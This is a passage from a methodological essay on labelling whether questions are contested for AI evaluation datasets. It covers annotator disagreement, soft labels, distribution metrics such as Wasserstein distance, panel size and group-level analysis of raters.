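But a larger panel cannot remove mistakes that its members share. If most annotators overestimate how angry the public would be about a topic, adding more annotators from the same pool will make the average more stable but not more accurate. The formula is for averages, whereas *DELPHI*'s final label is a yes or no, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on such labels. Having a second panel rate the same questions is the most direct way to find out how reliable the labels are.

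### Questions near the cutoff

A cutoff turns small differences in ratings into opposite labels. If all five annotators choose 4, a question's average just reaches the 4.0 that *DELPHI* requires. If one chooses 3 instead, the average drops to 3.8 and falls below the cutoff.

Suppose that, in a large pool of annotators, 50% would rate a question 5, 30% would rate it 4, 10% would rate it 3 and 10% would rate it 2. The pool's average is 4.2, so the question belongs above the cutoff, but about 24% of random five-person panels would put it below. Panels of 17 would still do so about 17% of the time. A question has to pass on both emotion and opposing opinions. If both ratings followed this pattern, between 24% and 42% of five-person panels would reject the question, depending on how strongly annotators' two ratings are correlated.

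A good number of questions probably also get in by luck, because far more questions lie below the cutoff than above it, and some of the ones below happen to draw a panel that rates them highly. The reliability of the average indicates how much this matters. Suppose the typical question in the sample averaged 2.5, and one question's panel gave it 4.2. With a reliability of 0.73, the best estimate of its underlying level is 2.5 + 0.73 × (4.2 − 2.5), or about 3.7, so a larger panel would probably put it below the cutoff.

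### Stricter panels, larger panels and trained ones

Some researchers have obtained cleaner labels by being selective about annotators. For *Controversy and Sentiment in Online News* (2014), Mejova, Zhang and colleagues asked US crowd workers to rate 2,000 common news words on a four-point scale of controversy. In a preliminary round, five workers judged each of 1,000 words, and the 94 words on which all five agreed became a test for later workers. The researchers kept only workers who largely matched those answers. They collected seven ratings per word and kept a label only if more than 60% of the workers chose it. They also dropped the "less controversial" category because workers hardly agreed on it, and were left with only 462 words.

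This screening catches careless workers, but it also excludes careful ones whose idea of controversy differs from the first group's. The procedure then removes most of the words that divided the workers who passed. This leaves a usable list of clear cases, with "gun" and "immigration" at one end and "thunderstorms" at the other, which was all Mejova and colleagues needed for their study of news language. But the procedure guarantees high agreement on the remaining words, so that agreement is poor evidence that people agree about what is controversial.

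Sznajder, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Controversy in Context*, used a larger panel. At least ten crowd workers considered each of 3,561 Wikipedia topics whose pages had editing restrictions, and marked those that "people are likely to argue about". Pairwise agreement between workers averaged a kappa of 0.532 (kappa is a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha). By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of ten such votes would have a reliability of roughly 0.92. They also gave each topic a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, which kept more of the information.

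These workers were not necessarily better judges than *DELPHI*'s annotators. They made a yes-or-no choice, and Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer rating scales produce more variable answers. Many of the topics were also easy cases, since 1,182 of them received no votes for being controversial. The workers also judged broad topics rather than questions, and Sun and colleagues point out that a topic can be controversial when a particular question about it is not. Abortion is a controversial topic, for instance, but "In what year did the US Supreme Court decide Roe v. Wade?" has an undisputed answer.

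Training annotators is another option, though the definition may have to be settled during the training. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), three linguistics students looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They counted an enthymeme only if the unstated part was itself controversial. The students kept asking what "controversial" covered, because some tweets made broad political claims that weren't clearly about either topic. The project defined it as content that could influence people's opinions, perceptions or behaviour on the two topics, and listed subtopics with examples.

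Alpha rose from 0.018 on the first set of 36 tweets to 0.454 on the third, with the sharpest rise after the new definition. These figures measure agreement on whether a tweet contained a relevant enthymeme, so they only indirectly reflect agreement about controversy. The sets were also small, and the students were gaining practice. Still, the timing of the rise suggests that annotators disagreed early on partly because they were applying different definitions.

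Alpha then fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, a drop that Pastor and Oostdijk trace to one annotator whose work deteriorated in streaks, particularly towards the end of a set. In the main project, which used a new team and fixed guidelines, alpha still ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches of tweets. Different groups of three annotators worked on different batches, which Pastor and Oostdijk consider the main cause of the variation. Alpha for contestedness labels may likewise depend as much on who the annotators are as on how clear the questions are.

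### Where the disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens group the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. They also distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which would recur if the same people labelled the same items again. For contestedness, six causes are useful to separate. The table shows how each could lead annotators to disagree about whether "Is nuclear power safe?" is a contested question.

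| Cause | How it could divide annotators | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One means to choose 4 and clicks 2. | The annotator gives a different rating next time. |
| Unclear wording | One reads "safe" as "safer than coal", another as "free of serious risk". | Their written reasons address different questions. |
| Missing knowledge | One has never come across opposition to nuclear power. | Their estimate of public opinion is far from the polls. |
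| Different populations | One is thinking of France, another of Germany. | They agree once the instructions name a country. |
| Different definitions | One looks for public anger, another for unresolved evidence. | They agree when they rate anger and evidence separately. |
| Different values | They differ on whether a tiny risk of disaster is a reasonable ground for opposition. | They still disagree after researchers have dealt with the other causes. |

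Missing context, like unclear wording, can lead annotators to disagree. Sznajder and colleagues give the example of "Pollution", which some people see as a neutral term and others associate with environmental debates. In the study of news words, the list of somewhat controversial terms included "february", which Mejova and colleagues tentatively attribute to Black History Month. A full question gives annotators more context than a single word, but they may still imagine different people asking it for different reasons.

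People can easily mistake a disagreement about definitions for one about facts. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) contrast the factual question of whether a tomato is healthier than an apple with the question of whether to call a tomato a fruit or a vegetable, which is about words. If annotators define "contested" differently, a clearer definition would help more than further evidence. Allen and Groth plan to ask people who reject a factual statement in their benchmark whether they dispute the facts or the meaning of a term. Researchers could ask the same of annotators who disagree about whether a question is contested.

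*DELPHI* partly tests how much annotators disagree because they define controversy differently. "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" provokes strong emotion but little disagreement, whereas "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" provokes disagreement but little emotion. If asked for a single rating of controversy, annotators could have split over whether such questions count. Sun and colleagues avoided this by asking about emotion and opposing opinions separately, yet alpha was only about 0.35 on each. Confusion between those two meanings therefore can't explain most of the disagreement among annotators.

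The instructions also named a very broad population, the "Western world". An annotator thinking of Texas and another thinking of Sweden could both follow the instructions and still rate a question about gun ownership differently.

Differences in values are the hardest cause of disagreement to remove. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people's moral values influenced their judgements of offensive language more than their geographic or cultural background did. Values would probably matter most under an epistemic definition, where annotators decide which views are reasonable. They should matter less when annotators only estimate public opinion, though such estimates have other problems.

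### Guessing what other people think

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, a bias psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the best-known demonstration, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated on average that about 62% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that about 33% would agree.

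This bias does not always make people disagree about whether a question is contested. On the contention measure, which is 0 for full consensus and 1 for an even split, an estimate of 62% gives 0.94 and one of 33% gives 0.88. The two groups of students disagreed about which choice was more popular, but both thought their peers were closely divided.

Projection matters more when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 90% of the public accepts one answer, which gives a contention of 0.36. Someone in the majority who thinks 95% accept it would put contention at 0.19 and probably call the question settled. Someone in the minority who thinks only 60% accept it would put contention at 0.96 and call the question contested. False consensus should therefore divide annotators most over questions such as whether humans evolved, where a minority rejects a well-supported answer. On these questions, a wrong label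 is also most likely to reward false balance.

People also misjudge how far apart others are. In *The Perception Gap* (2019), the research organisation More in Common found that US Democrats and Republicans thought about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. Annotators who share this impression would probably overestimate how much the public disagrees about political questions and how emotional it is about them.

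Such errors can be so common that averaging doesn't remove them. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans about major climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Between 66% and 80% supported each policy, but on average people estimated support at 37% to 43%. If everyone who isn't a supporter counts as an opponent, true contention was between 0.64 and 0.90, while the estimates imply 0.93 to 0.98. Annotators who share this misconception could agree closely, and so have a high alpha, while all exaggerating how evenly the public is split.

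None of these three studies involved people labelling questions for an AI evaluation, so the size of the effect on contestedness labels is unknown. Trained annotators may do better than the general public. But as with expert opinion, it would be better for researchers to look up public opinion where good polls exist.

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to check how much disagreement comes from random inconsistency is to ask the same person again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowd workers label 200 pieces of text, 50 for each of four language tasks, and label them again two weeks later. Workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's labels 66.7% of the time. If they had differed only through random inconsistency, the two figures would have been about equal. The 7.5-point gap is therefore a rough measure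 of how much disagreement stable personal differences added, and it is much smaller than the 25.8% of cases in which workers changed their own label.

The balance would probably be different for ordinary items, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. It could also be different for contestedness, which was not one of their four tasks. But their results show why it is risky to assume that every split vote reflects different perspectives. Few researchers collect the data needed to check this. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported how consistent individual annotators were, out of more than 80,000 in the main computational linguistics archive.

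They also hoped that repeat ratings would show why people disagree. If annotators stick to their own labels but differ from one another, the item is presumably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is presumably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, with kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications did not predict how consistent the annotators had been. Repeat ratings can therefore show how much of the disagreement is unstable, but they have not been shown to separate the other causes. For example, an annotator who has never heard of opposition to nuclear power will probably give the same mistaken rating twice, which would look like a subjective difference.

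In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written reasons to try to separate mistakes from valid differences in natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason for it.

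In one item, a passage said that a newspaper's price for advertising inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to decide whether the inserts could cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the passage doesn't say, because it gives only a minimum, and both later stood by this. One answered that the passage contradicts the claim and another that it supports it, but both later rejected their own reasons.

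Annotators rejected about 11% of their own reasons on review. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels whose reasons a majority of the other annotators accepted. Much of the original disagreement was therefore error, but not all of it, since items still had an average of 1.5 different labels after annotators had reviewed their own work.

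The higher figure is weaker evidence of error, because removing labels that most other annotators reject tends to raise agreement even if the minority had good reasons. Self-review has a milder version of this problem. Annotators saw everyone's reasons at once, so someone who withdrew a label may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by a colleague. Persuasion seems especially likely when the label is about contestedness, since a colleague's reason might mention a poll or scientific report that the annotator did not know about.

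How much of the variation looks like error also depends on how researchers define error. Chew and colleagues analysed the same data in two ways. When they counted any departure from the panel's consensus as an error, differences between items mattered most, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that an annotator later disowned, differences between annotators mattered most, and differences between items almost vanished. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Four annotators are also too few to show how much people vary in general. The contrast still matters for measuring contestedness, because researchers who score annotators against a majority vote will tend to conclude that some questions are hard, while those who ask annotators to review their own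 labels may conclude that some annotators are less careful or less sure of their views.

Written reasons can also show that annotators disagree even when their labels match. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted the explanations in this dataset and a similar one by type of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned in the same way tended to choose the same label, but those who chose the same label agreed less often on the type of reasoning. Similarly, three annotators could all label nuclear power as contested, one because they have seen a divided poll, another because they remember angry protests, and the third because they think the evidence on low-dose radiation is inconclusive. They would probably disagree about a question that met only some of these criteria.

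Reasons won't necessarily show that someone has misjudged the public, because a mistaken belief about public opinion can sound perfectly sensible. To detect this, researchers can ask annotators separate questions:

- What is your own answer?
- What percentage of US adults do you think would give each answer?
- Could a well-informed person reasonably give a different answer from yours?

If annotators' estimates of public opinion lean towards their own answers, they are probably projecting. If the estimates are wrong in the same direction whatever the annotator's own answer, the panel shares a misconception, which a poll can correct. Answers to the third question reflect differences in values and standards of evidence. Two annotators might both correctly estimate that 60% of Americans consider nuclear power safe, yet disagree about whether the other 40% have reasonable grounds. Neither showing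 them another poll nor adding more annotators would settle that disagreement.

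## How can a label keep the disagreement?

Some disagreement about whether a question is contested will remain even after researchers have clarified the definition, looked up the polls and removed careless ratings. They then have to decide what to store as the label. Existing methods fall into three families, shown here with a panel that votes 3 to 2 for "contested":

| Method | Result for the 3 to 2 vote | Main assumption |
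|---|---|---|
| Latent-truth model | One label, with a probability that depends on each annotator's estimated error rates | Every question has a single correct label |
| Soft label | 60% "contested", 40% "settled" | Annotators are interchangeable members of the population of interest |
| Annotator-level model | A separate prediction for each of the five people | Each person labels in a consistent way that a model can learn |

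### Estimating one hidden answer

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is the standard latent-truth model. It starts from provisional labels, such as majority votes, and repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step estimates how often each annotator says "contested" for questions whose true label is "contested", and for those whose true label is "settled". The second step uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each question is contested, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.

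Suppose that half of all questions are truly contested and that each annotator is right 80% of the time. Each vote for "contested" then multiplies the odds that the question is contested by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each vote for "settled" divides them by 4. A 3 to 2 vote for "contested" gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A 12 to 8 vote gives odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1, or 99.6%. The model assigns near certainty to one answer in the second case, even though the larger panel is just as divided as the smaller one.

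That certainty is appropriate if votes are noisy measurements of a fact. Contestedness can be such a fact under a social definition that names a population, because a good poll could establish how divided US adults are, for example. Even then, the basic method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it would produce the wrong label if most of the panel shared a misconception.

Under an epistemic definition, annotators may disagree about what counts as a reasonable view, and there is no agreed truth for the method to recover. The method would still treat the minority's judgements as errors and give those annotators less weight on other questions too. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), later versions can model subgroups of annotators but still assume one true label.

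Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to two datasets in which many people judged whether conversations were safe. In the one with more ratings, at least 104 people judged each conversation, yet the method gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of conversations. With labels from ten annotators, the method's output was about 13 times as far from the full panel's vote shares as those annotators' raw votes were. The method also estimated that annotators recognised truly safe conversations only 50% to 61% of the time, so it treated much of their disagreement as incompetence. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison with raw votes takes the full panel's vote shares as the correct answer. It therefore shows that the method discards disagreement, but not that its single label is wrong.

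### Keeping the distribution

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer. Unlike a majority vote, it lets a test penalise a model more for contradicting a unanimous panel than a divided one. Suppose a response's score is the share of annotators whose label it matches. All five annotators call capital punishment contested, so a response scores 1 point for mentioning the dispute and 0 for omitting it. Only three of the five call climate change contested, so a response scores 0.6 for mentioning the dispute and 0.4 for omitting it. Omitting the dispute therefore lowers the score by 1 point on capital punishment but by only 0.2 on climate change.

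Soft labels give every vote equal weight, including votes cast by mistake. When annotators mostly agree, random mistakes make them look more divided than they are. Asking annotators to review their own labels before the vote shares are calculated would remove some of these mistakes.

On a rating scale, the full distribution contains information that an average loses. Suppose ten annotators rate two questions from 1 ("clearly settled") to 5 ("clearly contested"):

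| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Entropy | 1.37 bits | 1.00 bit |

The annotators mostly agree that question A is moderately contested, but they are completely split over question B. The two questions have the same mean rating but different variances, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For question A, four of the ten ratings are one point from the mean and the rest are at the mean, so the variance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. For question B, every rating is two points from the mean, so the variance is 4.0.

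Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a randomly chosen rating. If *p* is the share of annotators who gave a particular rating, then:

entropy = −sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all ratings

Entropy is −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits for question A and −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1.00 bit for question B, so by this measure question A is more divided. Entropy ignores the order of the scale, so a rating of 5 counts as no further from 1 than a rating of 2 does. Question B's entropy would still be 1 bit if its annotators had split evenly between 3 and 4.

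Variance accounts for the order of the ratings but does not show whether annotators form opposing camps. On a scale of 1 to 5, it is 2.0 both when annotators spread evenly across all five ratings and when half choose 3, a quarter choose 1 and a quarter choose 5. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a separate "Opposition Index" to identify items on which annotators take opposing positions. Across three datasets, items with a high index were harder for models to predict, and the models often underestimated the opposition.

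### Scoring a predicted distribution

Researchers may want a model to predict how annotators would split, for example to estimate labels for questions nobody has rated. They then need a score that compares the predicted distribution with the annotators' distribution. In the formulas below, *p* is the share of annotators who chose an answer and *q* is the share the model predicted.

Cross-entropy is the most familiar score in machine learning:

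cross-entropy = −sum of *p* × log₂ *q*

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's prediction exactly matches the distribution of human ratings, and that minimum equals the entropy of the ratings. A perfect prediction therefore scores worse on a question that divides people than on one where they agree. Subtracting the entropy of the ratings fixes this and gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Both scores become infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that any annotator chose.

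Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then takes the mean of the two results. Comparing with the average avoids infinite values. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of ratings moved multiplied by the number of points they move. Moving half the ratings from 4 to 5 takes 0.5 units of work, while moving them from 2 to 5 takes 1.5.

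Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed soft micro F1, which measures overlap:

soft micro F1 = 2 × sum of the smaller of *p* and *q* ÷ sum of (*p* + *q*)

When each annotator chooses one answer, the score is the overlap between the two distributions. A score of 0.7 means the model predicted 70% of the judgements correctly.

These scores can rank the same predictions differently. The table shows the scores for question B, where half the ratings were 1 and half were 5. Lower is better for every score except soft micro F1.

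| Predicted ratings | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein | Soft micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Half 1, half 4 | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half 1, half 2 | Infinite | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal shares of all five | 2.32 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All 3 | Infinite | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The "all 3" prediction has the right mean but is worst, or joint worst, on every score. Only Wasserstein distance penalises predicting 4 less than predicting 2 when the true rating is 5. Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence rank a model that spreads its guesses evenly above one that predicts half 1 and half 4, while the other two scores rank them the other way round. Wasserstein distance seems the best fit for contestedness ratings, because a model that predicts two opposing camps still scores well if their positions are slightly wrong.

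Jensen-Shannon scores can also look deceptively good. Kurniawan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 20 to 80 split when annotators divide evenly. The overlap is 0.7, but one minus the divergence is about 0.93. They prove that the overlap is never higher than one minus the divergence when each item takes a single label.

To test which scores match expert judgement, 18 lawyers made about 1,200 comparisons between pairs of predictions from different training methods about which areas of law applied to a person's problem. With a small language model, RoBERTa, soft micro F1 correlated strongly with the lawyers' preferences (0.80), but so did the ordinary version that ignores disagreement (0.79). With the larger LLaMA 3 model, the Jensen-Shannon score had the highest correlation (0.54), but no correlation was statistically significant. These results come from one private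 dataset, so the case for soft micro F1 is stronger on ease of interpretation than on accuracy.

### How well models predict disagreement

Soft labels usually make better training data than majority votes. Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 training methods on six datasets, using six evaluation metrics and models of two sizes. Two simple methods did best overall. One trained the model on soft labels, and the other treated each annotator's label as a separate training example. Each beat majority-vote training in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Methods that modelled each annotator separately ranked lower on average.

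Annotator-level prediction did better in LeWiDi-2025, a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets that preserve disagreement. Its four tasks covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's own label, or both. Earlier editions scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because of its counterintuitive properties. They used Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with ordered scales and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between label shares, for the others.

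The three best systems overall all predicted individual labels first and combined them into a distribution. The winner, Opt-ICL, used a large language model and showed it examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Its success varied by task:

- On irony, a yes-or-no task, its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Predicting the same typical distribution for every item was off by about 26 points.
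- On sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, its average Wasserstein distance was 0.75, compared with 1.17 for the same simple strategy.

Part of the error on irony probably comes from small panels, since about five people labelled each exchange. Individual irony labels were also hard to predict. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of them wrong, barely better than the 31.6% from always predicting the most common label. On paraphrases, the best system cut the average error from 36% of the scale's length to 8%. The same four people rated every paraphrase and explained their ratings, whereas 506 people contributed to the irony dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may have made irony harder.

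Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether systems can predict a new annotator's judgements. A model that has learned how four particular people judge contestedness may be of little use for predicting how the wider population they represent would judge it.

A good average score also doesn't show that a model can tell which items divide people. To test this in *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each comment's dialect judge whether it was sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, soft labels or individual annotators' labels.

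Each model's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen disputed comment a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models trained on soft labels scored between 0.604 and 0.664. A baseline that used only weighted word counts and was trained without the individual votes scored between 0.586 and 0.600. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist, scored between 0.537 and 0.620.

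Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the annotators on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The training seems to have made predictions less certain on comments in general, rather than just on those where people disagree.

Three annotators are too few to show reliably which comments are disputed, which also lowers the models' scores. Suppose that half the comments would divide a large pool of annotators 50 to 50 and the rest 90 to 10. A three-person panel would be unanimous on 25% of the evenly divided comments and would split on 27% of the others. A model that predicted exactly how the whole pool divided on every comment would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.74. The models in the study may therefore have been closer to the achievable maximum than they appear, though they only slightly outperformed counting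 words.

### How many annotators are enough?

The number of annotators needed depends on what researchers want to learn. Kohli used 3,113 natural language inference items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli trained models on soft labels from random subsets of the annotators, then tested them against all 100 labels on other items. Soft labels from all 100 people gave better results than majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

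| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution (KL divergence) | Identifying which items divide people (entropy correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The match to the human distribution levels off near 10 annotators, whereas identifying divisive items takes roughly 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this gap arises because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few annotators can estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which a small panel often misses.

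Kohli also tried label smoothing, a substitute for real soft labels that mixes the same amount of artificial uncertainty into every majority label. Smoothing brought the model's predictions closer to the human label distribution but didn't help it identify divisive items, because smoothed labels make every question look equally uncertain. The correlation between predicted and human entropy stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every level of smoothing, about the same as with plain majority labels, while real soft labels raised it to 0.64.

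Entropy correlation ignores which answer people favour. A model that predicted 90% "settled" wherever annotators voted 90% "contested" would get a perfect score. This may be why, for RoBERTa, it matched the lawyers' preferences worse than any other score did. It is useful for finding divisive items, but researchers need another score to check which answer the model predicts for them.

Kohli expects the gap between the two measures to appear in other tasks, but not with the same numbers. A similar gap appeared on one of the safety-judgement datasets, where three annotators achieved 90% of the improvement in matching the distribution and 62% of that in identifying divisive items.

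The percentages in the table are about training data, but researchers who build a test also need to know how reliable its labels are. Kohli found, without using a model, that the entropy of an item's labels from three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy from all 100. The correlation was 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for 20. *DELPHI*'s five ratings per question are therefore probably too few to show which questions divide annotators, even if their average is fairly steady.

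The sampling error of a single soft label shows a similar pattern. If 60% of a large pool would call a question contested, the standard error of the observed share is about 22 percentage points with five annotators, 11 points with 20 and 7 points with 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies how strongly annotators polarise into opposing groups, concludes that 20 annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate. Adding more improves the estimate only slightly, and some variability remains however many there are.

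Language models are not yet a good replacement for the extra people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from three language-inference tasks and compared the models' vote shares with those of a large human panel. The models together had the same error as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per item, depending on the task. Because the models tend to make the same mistakes, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four people.

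### More questions or more annotators?

With a fixed budget, every additional annotator per question means fewer questions. Suppose *N* questions each receive *K* ratings from different people, and researchers want the average score across all questions. The uncertainty of that average is approximately:

variance = (variation between questions ÷ *N*) + (variation between annotators ÷ (*N* × *K*))

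If the budget allows 1,000 ratings, *N* × *K* is always 1,000 and the second term doesn't change. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, so the best choice is 1,000 questions with one rating each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings of AI systems based on human ratings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. The study had only three ratings per document to draw on, so it could not test panels of ten or more.

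When a score compares whole distributions, having few annotators per question lowers even a correct model's score. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people would call a question contested. The share in a panel of five will usually differ by chance, so the model will lose about 17 percentage points of overlap on average. With 20 annotators it loses about 9 points. Adding annotators reduces this average loss, while adding questions only makes it more predictable.

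Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and annotators per item to make an evaluation reproducible. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the adequate design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten annotators per item. Metrics that use the full distribution of responses benefited most from additional annotators. In earlier simulations comparing two AI models, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same total over more items.

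These findings are compatible because they apply to different goals. A researcher who wants only a model's average rate of acknowledgement should label many questions, whereas one who wants to know which questions are contested needs more annotators per question. With the same number of ratings, *DELPHI* could have had 20 annotators for each of about 7,300 questions, still a very large test set, instead of five for each of 29,201.

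*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to those with a strong consensus. Researchers could, for example, start with five annotators per question and add more wherever they split. This would miss some divisive questions, since a small panel can agree by chance. Adding annotators to a random sample of the unanimous questions would show how often this happens.

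### What vote shares leave out

Even a soft label from hundreds of annotators shows only how many people gave each answer. A 60 to 40 split caused by unclear wording looks the same as one caused by a difference in values.

Vote shares also don't show whether the minority has a good case. If 5% of annotators call the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction contested, they might be the only ones who know that some specialists blame volcanic eruptions. Another 5% might call the shape of the Earth contested because they have watched misleading videos. A test that gave both minorities equal weight would measure contestedness in the social sense but not the epistemic one.

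The shares also don't show who disagreed. A 60 to 40 split could appear in every part of a population, or it could come from two groups that each agree internally. Storing each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier would show whether the same people dissent together on many questions. To find out what those people have in common, researchers would also need information about their backgrounds and enough annotators from each group to compare the groups.

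## What does reporting results by group reveal?

Disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for groups of people or kinds of item instead of giving one average. When annotators split on a question, it can show whether they disagree within every group or whether one group disagrees with another.

The same method applies when people grade a model's responses. Suppose 70% of raters consider a response about gun control fair. Developers would probably be satisfied if the figure were 70% among both gun owners and everyone else. They would be less satisfied if only 40% of gun owners thought the response fair, compared with 80% of the others, but the average would still be 70% if gun owners made up a quarter of the panel.

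### Do groups differ by more than chance?

Researchers developed much of the method on safety ratings of chatbots. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, rated for safety by a large and demographically diverse group. In the part called DICES-350, 104 US raters judged all 350 conversations on 16 aspects of safety, for a total of 582,400 judgements. Another part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question, according to *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data to test how well language models simulate people's answers.

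Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a way to find out whether a group's judgements in such data are distinctive. They calculate how much members of the group agree with one another (in-group cohesion) and how much members agree with everyone else (cross-group cohesion). The ratio of the two is the Group Association Index:

group association = in-group cohesion ÷ cross-group cohesion

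Cohesion can be any measure of agreement. One option is Krippendorff's alpha within the group, along with a similar statistic that compares only members with non-members. Suppose half of all labels in each group are "contested", so two labels drawn at random would differ 50% of the time. If two members differ on 25% of questions, in-group cohesion is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.50. If a member and a non-member differ on 30%, cross-group cohesion is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. The index is 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25.

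An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, so the grouping explains none of the disagreement. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that something else divides the group. Readers need to consider the ratio alongside the two figures used to calculate it, because cohesion of 0.10 within a group and 0.05 across groups gives an index of 2 even though agreement is low in both cases. The index also doesn't show in which direction a group differs, so researchers need to report how often each group chose each label.

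Some differences between groups will appear by chance even if group membership has no effect. Standard significance tests are unsuitable because they assume independent observations, and one rater's 350 judgements all reflect that person's habits. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters at random, keeping each rater's judgements together, and recalculate the statistic each time. If 200 of 10,000 shuffles produce a higher value than the real grouping, the p-value is 0.02.

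Their formula counts only shuffles on the side of the distribution where the real value falls. As a result, when groups don't truly differ, about 10% of tests will give a p-value below 0.05. Doubling the p-value brings this false alarm rate down to the usual 5%.

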